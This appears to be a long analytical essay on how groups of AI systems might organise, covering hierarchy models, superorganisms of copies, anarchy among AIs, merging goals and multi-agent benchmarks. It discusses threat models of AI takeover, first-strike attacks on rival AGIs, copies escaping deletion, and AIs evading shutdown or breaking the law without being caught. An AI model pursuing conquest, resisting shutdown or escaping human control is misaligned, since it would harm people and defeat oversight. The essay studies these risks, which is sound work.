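In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treats managers as processors of limited capacity. He measures an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. In a simple version of the model, a processor needs one step to read a number and add it to a running total, and sending a total to another processor takes no time.

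One processor needs 1,000 steps to add 1,000 numbers. A tree with three levels is much faster. At the bottom, 100 processors add ten numbers each, which takes ten steps. Ten processors in the middle then add ten subtotals each, and one at the top adds the last ten. The tree uses 111 processors and finishes in 30 steps. (Simon's watchmaker Hora also built 111 units, but to limit the damage from interruptions.)

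| Arrangement | Processors | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1,000 |
| 32 subordinates with roughly equal shares, one superior | 33 | 64 |
| Three levels, ten inputs each | 111 | 30 |
| Radner's fastest tree | 128 | 15 |

The three-level tree wastes time because the upper processors are idle while the lower ones work. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) explains how Radner's fastest tree avoids this. All 128 processors start by adding seven or eight numbers each, which takes eight steps. Half of them then pass their totals to the other half, which add them in one step. The number still working halves again each round until one is left, which takes seven rounds and brings the total to 15 steps. In general, with N numbers and P processors, where P is a power of two, the time is N/P, rounded up, plus log₂ P. Quadrupling the processors to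 512 would reduce the time by only four steps, to 2 + 9 = 11.

The processor at the top of the three-level tree could add all the numbers by itself, but it finishes 33 times sooner with subordinates. It also doesn't have to keep track of everything, since it reads only ten subtotals. For this task, that contradicts both halves of Wentworth's claim that a mind able to keep track of everything needs no subordinates, while any other mind will be a bottleneck in a large hierarchy.

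Addition is unusually convenient, though, because a subtotal contains everything the next processor needs. The same is true of finding the largest of many numbers. But a summary of an engine design may omit the detail that makes the engine fail. Trees of processors therefore seem to need work that divides cleanly, as Wentworth says markets do.

The example also assumes that processing power comes in small, slow units. *The Hierarchical Organization of Management in the Firm* (Cukrowski, 1995) shows that dividing the work is worthwhile only if processing has decreasing returns, meaning that a centre takes longer when its resources and its workload both double. If an engineer could combine the 111 processors into one that was 111 times as fast, it would finish in the time of about nine ordinary steps, much sooner than the three-level tree. Wentworth would then be right that the AI should do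 everything itself.

Present computers gain much more from running many calculations in parallel than from running a single sequence faster, which favours the tree. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to count minds, because an AI that "does everything itself" might do so by running 111 instances.

### Orders and changing ranks

The processors in an adding tree pass information upwards without giving orders. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Geanakoplos and Milgrom in which managers do give orders. A superior tells each manager how many resources its part of the organisation may use, and the manager divides them among its subordinates. There is no conflict between the managers, since they all want the lowest total cost. The chain of command exists to bring more managers' attention to each decision.

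In that model, the best number of managers first rises and then falls as managers become more able, because bad managers are not worth their wages and a few excellent ones can find all the available savings. This supports a weaker version of Wentworth's claim, in which greater ability eventually reduces the number of managers, though moderate ability may increase it.

The same agents need not stay at the top. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, note that when work arrives repeatedly, the efficient networks in Radner's model are not hierarchical. Different managers handle each batch, and a manager does not always work with the same colleagues. *Hierarchies and information-processing organizations* models a different class of problems and finds that giving each subordinate a single superior often wastes some of the members' capacity.

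Meagher and colleagues still assume a fixed hierarchy in their own model, partly because constantly changing who reports to whom would have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Those drawbacks are probably much smaller for identical copies, which don't have to get to know a new boss. Rank could depend on the task, with a copy directing one task and working at the bottom of the next.

### How large one organisation could grow

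If shared goals remove the need for supervision, they might also remove a limit on an organisation's size. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, software that reproduces the working of a human brain closely enough to replace a person in almost any mental job. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a seminar the same year, Shulman made the argument about intelligent software in general.

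Much of a superorganism's advantage comes from its members' willingness to be deleted. Its operators could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for a short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman suggests this might multiply output several times over for tasks of less than an hour. Operators could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the others. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this treatment.

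Deletion would also keep the copies loyal. Operators could test one emulation's motives exhaustively, run many copies from the same saved state, and delete and replace each one before its experiences changed its values. Shulman expects competition to spread this arrangement. If emulations multiplied until their wages barely paid for their hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

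The AI writer Wei Dai extended the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Many industries favour large firms, for example because fixed costs are high, but the rising costs of coordinating people eventually stop firms from growing. Dai argues that if all the workers were AGIs loyal to the chief executive, almost all the costs that arise from differing values would disappear, so nobody would need to audit the staff or guess what they were hiding.

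Monopolies in different industries could then merge and charge each other only the cost of producing one more unit, which removes a loss that separate monopolies cause. Dai sees no efficiency reason against having copies of one AGI run a whole economy, and thinks some countries might nationalise everything for this purpose. Bostrom had earlier observed in *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own.

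Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that communication takes effort even when values are shared. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was understanding a large and complicated plan, rather than disagreeing with the company's aims. Dai answered that a firm with loyal managers could run its divisions almost as separate companies, with a chief executive who stepped in only when coordinating them would help. Shah worried that such divisions would no longer face competitors, so nobody could tell whether a better one was possible. He came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the bigger problem, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

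Delay limits an organisation even when nobody has any reason to lie. In the model of Meagher and colleagues, managers estimate a quantity that keeps changing. Taking more observations reduces the error from measurement, but processing them takes longer, so the estimate is older by the time anyone uses it. Suppose two managers share ten observations. They need five steps to read them and one more to combine their results, and can then start again. If a single observation has an error variance of 1 and the quantity drifts with a variance of 0.01 per step, their average squared error is

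1/10 + (6 + 5/2) × 0.01 = 0.185.

A lone manager who uses one fresh observation at each step has an error of 1.01. But with a drift of 0.2, the pair's error is 1.8 and the lone manager's is only 1.2. In a fast-changing world, a large unified organisation would therefore have to leave many decisions to small units. Dai's divisions allow for this, but they also show that the argument is mainly about ownership and goals, since one AGI could own an entire economy in which most decisions were local.

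If several countries had AI systems of similar ability, each could unify its economy in the same way, and the result might be a few very large organisations rather than a single one. To dominate the others, one of them would need a lead in something besides size.

### How copies could come to disagree

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the gains from shared values are smaller than Shulman supposed. He says that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights would secure most of the benefits more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy would stop running when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson thinks Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than present ones.

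Hanson also doubts that a large mind's values are separate from the rest of it. If copies adapt to different work, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Replacing the copies with fresh ones prevents this but discards what they have learned. There may be no easy way to combine the skills of a thousand specialists into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job.

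Dai accepts that emulations face this trade-off, because the best emulation for each job may be a copy of a different person. He expects an AGI to do better because its copies could probably specialise and still share the organisation's values. This seems possible if an AI's skills and goals are easier to separate than a person's, but he gives no evidence that they are. An organisation that was unsure whether its copies still shared its values would have to keep testing them, which would bring back some of the inspection that Carson attributes to hierarchy.

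Copies that haven't changed can also conflict if each one's goal refers to itself. Suppose an AI wants as much computing power as it can get, and someone copies it. Each now wants the power for itself, so their identical values don't make them a team. A reader of Hanson's essay made this point about emulations, arguing that if they all put the individual first, they would gain little of a superorganism's advantage.

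Shulman suggests why such an AI (A) might change its goals before copying itself. If A cares equally about its future copies B and C, it will usually do best if they care equally about each other, since otherwise they may waste resources competing. A can arrange this only if it foresees the problem and can edit its copies' motives. Once B and C exist with selfish goals, each would prefer the other to make the sacrifice.

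### The same mistake many times

Even perfectly loyal copies can all make the same mistake. Garicano and Prat discuss a model by Sah and Stiglitz in which imperfect evaluators screen projects. Suppose a bad project has a 20 per cent chance of looking good to any one evaluator. If two evaluators must both approve it and their errors are independent, it passes with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the second evaluator is a copy of the first that sees the same evidence and judges it the same way, it will repeat the error, and the probability stays at 20 per cent however many such copies are added.

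Schulte and Grüner found that Radner's fastest tree leads to better choices than two trees with a more regular structure when each comparison of two options may go wrong. But their model assumes that errors occur independently, so the result offers little reassurance about copies that share a blind spot.

Uniformity is sometimes an advantage. Garicano and Prat describe a result by Prat that a team should be uniform if its members' actions are worth more when they match, and mixed if one member's action can substitute for another's. Soldiers who must move together benefit from reacting alike, even when they are wrong, whereas people searching for a new drug do better if they make different mistakes, because only one of them has to succeed.

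*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* bases much of its case for diversity on this kind of search. Its example is stomach ulcers, which researchers long attributed to excess acid. An influential study in 1954 appeared to rule out bacteria, and most of the field stopped looking for them. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for a bacterial cause. A more uniform community might have abandoned the correct hypothesis. Groups that work in partly separate clusters are less likely to do this, because an early result does not persuade everyone at once.

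This is a good argument for different methods and assumptions, but not for different goals. The ulcer researchers presumably all wanted to find the cause. An AI organisation could assign some copies to an unpopular hypothesis, or train several different models to want the same result. It is less clear how far instructions alone can make copies of one model err independently. If real variety requires separately trained models, their goals may be harder to keep identical, and the organisation could lose some of the gain from being a team.

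### Whether ranks without coercion are anarchy

A group of like-minded copies is a hierarchy in the structural sense if some of them assign work to others, as in the model of Geanakoplos and Milgrom. An adding tree fits that definition poorly because information in it only moves upwards. Ajesiroo equates hierarchy with domination and would presumably call neither arrangement a hierarchy, because no copy imposes anything on another.

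A group of copies can have ranks and still be anarchic in the technical sense. The copies might follow a coordinator because doing so serves their shared goal, so the coordinator could have authority without any means of compelling them.

Shulman's superorganism is a harder case because it deletes its members. Deletion need not be coercive as long as every copy consents, but once the others delete a copy that refuses, the group has an enforcer and is no longer anarchic. A company that can shut down all the copies is also an authority over them, even if they work together peacefully.

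Anarchists might disagree about whether to object to such a group. Someone who rejects every right to command would object to the coordinator. Carson objects that authority benefits some people at others' expense, but copies with one goal would have nobody to exploit.

Even if the copies need no coercion among themselves, they could be used to coerce outsiders. Shulman notes that a superorganism could supply a state with an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. The state could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. In either case, residents would live under a common authority with unusually reliable enforcers.

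## AI systems with different goals and no common ruler

Two organisations of loyal copies could each be free of internal conflict and still compete for the same energy and computers. With no common enforcer, their relations would be anarchic, like those among states. Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known theory of how states behave under anarchy in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Unlike citizens, states have no government above them to turn to for protection, so they have to provide their own security, which Waltz called self-help.

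States can rely on self-help without constantly being at war. Waltz thought that when one state becomes threatening, others tend to arm or ally against it, which makes it hard for any state to take over. Coalitions stopped Napoleon, for example. But this balancing can fail. In ancient China, the kingdom of Qin conquered its rivals one after another and founded an empire in 221 BC.

Waltz assumed little about what states are like inside, except that they want to survive, so his theory might apply to AI systems too. But states grow slowly, and their neighbours usually have years to respond. An AI system that could copy itself onto new hardware in a day might outgrow its rivals before they had agreed on an alliance.

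### When cooperation pays without an enforcer

Agents that expect to deal with each other again can sometimes cooperate without a ruler. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single encounter, an agent gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

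Now suppose they play repeatedly, and each gives the next round a weight δ, between 0 and 1, relative to the present one. This weight can represent patience or the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. Two agents that keep cooperating each get

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good as cheating if

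3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For example, if δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating is worth 6.5.

The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation between AI systems, but it doesn't ensure that cooperation begins. If two systems expect each other to cheat, neither has a reason to start cooperating. Permanent retaliation also means that one mistake can end cooperation for good. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each round that a system mistakes cooperation for cheating, cooperation will last about 100 rounds on average, which fast AI systems might complete in a second. They would need milder punishments, which deter cheating less.

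### What AI systems would change

Better records would make cooperation easier to sustain. If an agent can cheat for k rounds before anyone notices, it gets 5 in each round, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. If k is 10, δ must be at least 0.93. AI systems that logged every transaction and shared the logs could bring k close to 1.

AI systems might also be able to prove what they will do. Suppose each agent shows the other its program, and the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Neither agent can then gain by switching to a program that cheats, even if they meet only once. But this works only if each agent runs the program it showed, and an agent that can produce a convincing proof might also be able to fake one.

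Easily obtained new identities would undermine reputation. An agent that can change its name after every fraud gets 5 in each round instead of the 3 it would get by being honest, however much it values the future. Charging newcomers a fee, c, would help. If c is at least 2/δ, or about 2.2 when the discount factor δ is 0.9, an agent that cheats every time and buys a new name for each later round does no better than an honest one. Somebody has to keep the register of names, but a shared ledger could do it without a ruler, as long as copies of an agent could not outvote the ledger's honest members. Copying also makes blame harder to assign, since one copy may have cheated while the others kept their word.

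The argument also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose an agent can try to destroy its rival, getting 5 in every round if it succeeds and 1 in every round if it fails. If q is the chance of success, attacking beats cooperating, which gives 3 in every round, when 5q + (1 − q) > 3, or q > 0.5. This threshold is the same however much the agent values future rounds, so patience no longer deters it from attacking.

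War can break out even when both sides agree about who would probably win. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of defeating B. They could avoid the damage of war by holding a lottery with the same odds instead. But if A lost the lottery, nobody could make it accept the result. It could attack anyway, which would raise B's total chance of defeat to 96 per cent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8). B therefore has little reason to accept the lottery. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and AI systems that could reliably bind themselves to agreements would avoid it.

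### Conquest by a leader

One way for anarchy to end is that somebody wins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a contest in which the first power-seeking AGI tries to disable the second before it can protect itself. Let A be the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the rival's lag behind the leader. The attack succeeds if

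A < L + D.

If the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence is safe with 12 days to spare. If the attack takes 6 days to prepare and the rival is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily. The time an AGI takes to develop its abilities makes no difference in the simple model, because it is the same for both.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks may well take less time than defences, at least in computer security when neither side has invested much. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that they found the same flaw is only 1 in 10, so the attack will probably work. If each finds five, the chance that the defender has repaired all five of the attacker's flaws is 1 in 252. But if both find all ten, the defender is safe. Very capable AI systems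 might be thorough enough to find every flaw, which would give defence the advantage.

An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a failed attack could lose it trade or provoke retaliation. An AGI also might not know that it is the leader, which would make preparing a defence more attractive. Additional rivals also favour defence, since an attacker has to beat all of them. If it had a 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, it would beat all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. But the results might not be independent if the rivals ran similar software, since one flaw could bring down all ten.

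How far competitors lag behind the leader probably matters most. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers a world of many powerful AIs more likely than a world with one, partly because competitors are close together and greater intelligence brings diminishing returns. Physical limits on hardware would also slow down a leader trying to improve itself. These are reasons to expect a small lag at the start, but weaker reasons to expect it to stay small once AI systems are doing most AI research.

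### Protection agencies that become a state

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a gentler route in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wanted to show that a state could arise without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights, and he started with people who mostly behave morally. His account has four main steps:

1. People without a state join together to defend their rights, and some of them turn protection into a business.
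2. Clients of different agencies quarrel, and the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, clients move or change agencies until each agency has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court. Nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system.
3. This dominant agency forbids outsiders to enforce their own rights against its clients by methods it considers unreliable.
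4. It owes the outsiders compensation for this restriction, and the cheapest way to pay is to protect them as well. It is now a minimal state.

The first step seems plausible for AI systems because they would need protection from hacking and the theft of computing power. Large agencies would have an advantage because a defence that works for one client can protect all the others with almost no extra work.

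Anarchists who favour free markets reject the second step. Murray Rothbard, for example, argued that agencies could send their disputes to a court and still remain separate companies, choosing a different judge for each case. The economist Tyler Cowen warned that if agencies cooperate closely enough to make one another obey a judge, they can probably also agree to shut out newcomers and raise prices. A network that could do this would hold much of a state's power, even if no company in it had a majority of the clients.

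In his third step, Nozick argued that the dominant agency has a right to restrict outsiders, but an agency of AI systems could restrict them simply because it was strong enough. Strength alone would not lead it to take the fourth step, which is to protect those outsiders. An agency with no moral commitments would protect them only if it benefited from doing so. Competition among AI systems could therefore produce a monopoly on force without ever producing a state that protects everyone, and people might well be among the outsiders.

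### Merging goals

AI systems might also end anarchy by agreement. Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge, in *trade or merge?*. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company has to keep checking that its managers and staff serve its interests. Two AIs could avoid both kinds of problem by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, and then giving it everything they know and own.

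The parties would have to inspect the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. AIs that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the changes. That process could stop when only two groups remained, since no third party would be left to check them.

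A merged AI that maximises a weighted average of two goals may spend everything on one of them. Suppose A and B merge and have 100 units of energy, each of which can produce 1 unit of what A wants or 2 units of what B wants. If their goals have equal weight, the merged AI will spend all the energy on B's goal. If A's goal has twice the weight of B's, every way of dividing the energy is equally good, but the slightest change in productivity will give one side everything. An agent that valued every unit of what it wants equally might accept a fair gamble over which side that would be. An agent that wanted to be sure of getting something would insist on another formula, or on a rule that reserved part of the energy for its goal.

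The two sides also have to bargain over how much weight each gets. Each would want to look as strong as possible, and an agent might gain more weight by threatening to do damage than by honestly offering help. If they disagree about the future, each may accept terms that give it more weight if its predictions come true, so influence in the merged AI would shift towards the better forecaster.

Dai's proposal also requires goals that someone can identify and combine. A neural network trained on many tasks may have no separate part that contains its goals, and nobody yet knows how to extract them reliably. Dai acknowledged that his argument may seem to assume that an intelligent system is an optimiser. If some AIs had easily read goals, they could merge, and the gains might let them outcompete AIs that could not. Whether this would happen depends on how much capability AIs would lose by being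 designed to have readable goals.

Even an imperfect merger into a single successor might be better for two AIs than a balance of power, because it would remove the risk of war between them. But handing over all its assets would be dangerous for either AI if the other could keep some back. They would probably have to build the successor where both could watch and transfer their resources gradually, so that neither ever gained much by stopping halfway.

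### Resistance and lock-in

William Gillis doubts that a superintelligence could plan an economy, and he also doubts that it could easily crush resistance. It would have to predict people using approximate models, which would sometimes fail. New technology gives rebels more ways to attack, and a ruler has to guard against all of them. In his view, people and other AI systems could deter a would-be ruler without outwitting it if together they were so unruly and dangerous that fighting them would do it too much harm. Even weak resistance might slow it down and force it to deal with others, which would give its competitors time to catch up.

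Gillis relies on attack being easier than defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use almost the same premise to argue that a leader could conquer its rivals. Both inferences can be correct, because an advantage for attackers helps whoever strikes first and, after a takeover, helps any rebels who still control something they can attack with. A ruler that had seized most of the world's computers and factories in its first strike might leave them very little.

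Rebels also succeed partly because rulers need their subjects. An occupying army needs food, labour and information, which people can withhold. An AI with its own robots and power stations would need none of this from people. Gillis remarks that ants still cover the planet although people are far more powerful, but ants have almost no influence over what people build on top of them. His better suggestion is to act early, with norms against secrecy and severe sanctions on anything that looks like a path to unchecked power. This could work while the would-be ruler is still weak, but Gillis wants it done without governments, and it is unclear who else could inspect a large data centre whose owner refused entry.

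Acting early would matter even more if the first arrangement were permanent, as Williams (2025) claims it would be in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*. He expects AGI to lead to monopolies and hierarchies if it comes first, and decentralised collective intelligence, a network of many cooperating minds, to lead to stable cooperation if it does. In either case, he argues, feedback and control over resources would make a later switch practically impossible.

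Williams proposes testing this theory with simulations and historical case studies. For now, it depends largely on how he describes the two options. He treats AGI as a system that maximises its own fitness and the decentralised network as one that maximises collective fitness, so the first would be expected to lead to competition and the second to cooperation. He cites research on technologies that remained dominant because they were adopted early, but early decentralisation does not always last. The internet began with open protocols that anyone could use, and a few large companies now handle much of its traffic.

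A single ruler seems more likely to become permanent than a decentralised order. A ruler can use its power to prevent rivals from appearing, whereas a decentralised order has nobody whose job is to preserve it, and one successful conquest or a series of mergers can end it. If a decentralised order has a 1 per cent chance each year of giving way to a ruler that never falls, the odds that it survives 70 years are about even. Over a long enough period, it would almost certainly end. This conclusion depends on the ruler being permanent, which no human empire has been, and on the yearly risk not shrinking towards zero as defences improve.

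### Institutions for many systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) suggests an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate, with human help, to stop any AI that tries to exploit or dominate the others. He models it on the reverse dominance hierarchies that Boehm described among foragers. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, a sovereign to whom people gave up power in return for protection.

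Boehm's foragers acted together when someone became a threat but had no permanent ruling body, whereas Hobbes's sovereign was meant to be permanent. If the AIs formed a coalition only when they needed one, anarchy would continue. If they instead handed their power to a standing body, that body would be a central authority, and a worldwide one would be a singleton.

Hendrycks acknowledges that a Leviathan of either kind works only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined. Suppose one AI controls 30 per cent of the world's computing power and seven others control 10 per cent each. If strength depends only on computing power, any four of the seven could defeat the leader, but each would prefer to let the others take the risk. If the leader controls 55 per cent, all seven together are too weak. Hendrycks also notes that wealth and power are often very unequal, and that even a stronger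 coalition might find robust AI systems hard to destroy.

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose building order into a market instead. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them and by how freely they interact with the human economy. They expect that, if nothing changes, an economy will emerge that nobody designed and that interacts so freely with the human one that a crash among agents could spread to everyone else. They suggest separate currencies for agents, to slow the spread of a crisis, and credentials that let agents prove who they are. Auctions could help divide resources fairly. For instance, two personal assistants seeking the same hotel room could bid for it, and the loser could receive compensation to spend on something its user cares about more.

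Such a market could be unfair. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A completely sealed economy would be useless, and even partial insulation is hard to achieve because it depends on many companies, each of which may gain by connecting its own agents to the outside world.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if general intelligence first appears in a network of agents rather than in a single system. In their example, one agent gathers market news, another extracts figures from company documents, a third analyses trends, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report that no single agent could have produced. With enough such skills, the network could reach AGI without anyone noticing, possibly even without an orchestrator. They propose four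 layers of protection: market design, safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would check important outputs before these affected the real world.

Combining the layers adds much safety only if they fail for different reasons. AI monitors copied from one model would tend to miss the same dangers, much as copied evaluators would approve the same bad projects. Both DeepMind proposals also assume that people or their institutions can set and enforce the rules. The proposals usefully describe how to govern many agents from above, but they give little evidence that agents could govern themselves.

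### What would happen to people

Peace among AI systems need not protect humans. Some people hope it would, because AI systems would need laws against theft among themselves and could extend those laws to people with little extra effort. European colonial history suggests otherwise. The European powers had fought one another for centuries, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African ruler took part. The agreement reduced the risk of war between Europeans but did little to protect the people whose land they were claiming. AI systems that had merged would not need property laws among themselves, so people could not rely on being protected by them.

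Weaker parties sometimes survived between rival empires. Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. People might likewise be useful to some AI systems against others. But Hendrycks admits that people could offer advanced AIs very little, even though he thinks a Leviathan would need a symbiotic relationship with humans to keep it from colluding against them. Developers might build AIs that can function properly only if humans are well, though he expects evolutionary pressure to produce AIs that get around this dependence.

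AI systems also differ from empires in that people build them, and some of these systems might sincerely want to help. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome under a single AGI ruler. In a large population, about a tenth of the AGIs will share human values and may protect people as part of a coalition.

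This argument is strongest if the AGIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. If each of twenty independent systems has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If similar training methods make all twenty succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10 per cent. The friendly systems would also have to survive and keep their influence. A tenth of the weight in a merged AI's goals might bring people nothing if other goals were easier to satisfy, as in the example of A and B.

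Having many AI systems brings other dangers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AGIs could kill people who had no part in them, and that frequent conflict might make a single ruler safer. Competition can also do harm without war. Hendrycks describes companies that give their AIs more and more freedom because those that hesitate fall behind. An AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will often earn more, and other companies will copy it. Mergers between AIs could add to this pressure, because an AI that people can shut down is an awkward partner for one that they cannot. Developers might have to choose between keeping control of their AI and letting it join a winning coalition.

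Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, sorts possible outcomes by Aristotle's types of government. Rule by one AI could be a good monarchy or a tyranny, depending on the AI's goals. A few competing AIs would most likely form an oligarchy that served itself. Inoue prefers a third possibility, an ecosystem of people and AI systems that depend on one another, because each would then have a reason to keep the whole system stable. This argument requires the dependence to be mutual. Once AI systems could run their own factories and power stations, they would hardly depend on people, even though people would still depend on them.

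A single ruler could prevent arms races and wars between AI systems, and if it had the right goals, people might be safer under it than under any balance of power. But no other system would be strong enough to correct a mistake in its goals. Its developers would have to get those goals right before it took power, probably without having tested how it behaved when nobody could stop it. It would then have to remain trustworthy for as long as it ruled, through every change it made to itself.

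## What groups of AI agents do now

Researchers can already watch language-model agents work in groups, in one case with about 1,200 members, though nobody has yet seen AI systems conquer one another or merge their goals. In most of these groups, a designer decided beforehand which agents would talk to each other and which could overrule the rest. Such experiments show what works for present models, but only groups with some freedom to choose can show how agents would organise themselves. Far fewer groups have had that freedom, and people had usually arranged part of the result in advance.

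### Forms that designers impose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Teams and single agents had the same total budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table gives averages over 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

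| Arrangement | How it works | Success | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately; nobody compares their results | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator divides the work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with each other until they agree | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
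| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct exchange | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, a central coordinator hardly affected success. Decentralised teams did slightly better than centralised ones, and neither differed much from an agent working alone. Only the independent agents, which could not correct each other, did clearly worse.

The error figures estimate, from the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Judging by the success rates in the table, independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, while centralised and decentralised teams failed almost exactly as often as a single agent. After Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures of coordination, error amplification by itself did not predict performance.

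The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Whether the work could be divided mattered much more than whether anyone was in charge. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised success from 35 to 63 per cent, and decentralised teams reached 61. One agent could follow regulatory news while others read company filings or studied operations. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent. To make a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory, which the crafting agent could have quickly done itself.

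Adding agents tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This was the study's most robust statistical result, and it gives modest support to Wentworth's view that a sufficiently capable AI would do the work itself instead of directing subordinates.

In a smaller experiment on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in teams. Centralised teams did better with strong sub-agents than with a strong orchestrator, for all three companies' models. The agent in charge did not need to be the most capable, so the ability to coordinate and the ability to do the work may well end up in different agents.

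Bigger teams spend more effort on talking. For n agents, the number of turns in the study was roughly

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and, by extrapolation, about 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little capacity for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher optimum for a different measure. When agents developed applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and coordination increased token use in larger teams.

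Neither number is likely to be a general limit. The average budget in the first study was only 4,800 tokens per trial, or 1,200 per agent in a team of four. Agents with millions of tokens could communicate much more.

### Seven states as software

*When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) takes its designs for groups of AI agents from political history. Its versions of Qin and Han China, the Mongol Empire and the Soviet party-state are chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. The Tang China version adds a reviewer that can send plans back, and the United States version has five reviewing stages. In the version of Edo Japan, an orchestrator hands out work to four agents that act independently. In the version of Athens, seven agents vote on a proposal.

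They tested each design with three models on PinchBench, which has 23 fairly short office tasks, and on ClaweBench, which has 104 tasks with more steps. The first three columns give PinchBench scores in per cent, and the last two give the three models' average score on each benchmark.

| Institution | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average, PinchBench | Average, ClaweBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
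| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 | 61.2 | 35.7 |
| Qin and Han China | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 | 58.3 | 43.4 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 | 57.6 | 40.6 |
| Athens | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 | 46.4 | 36.1 |
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Soviet party-state | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 | 44.6 | 42.1 |
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| United States | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 | 35.7 | 35.0 |

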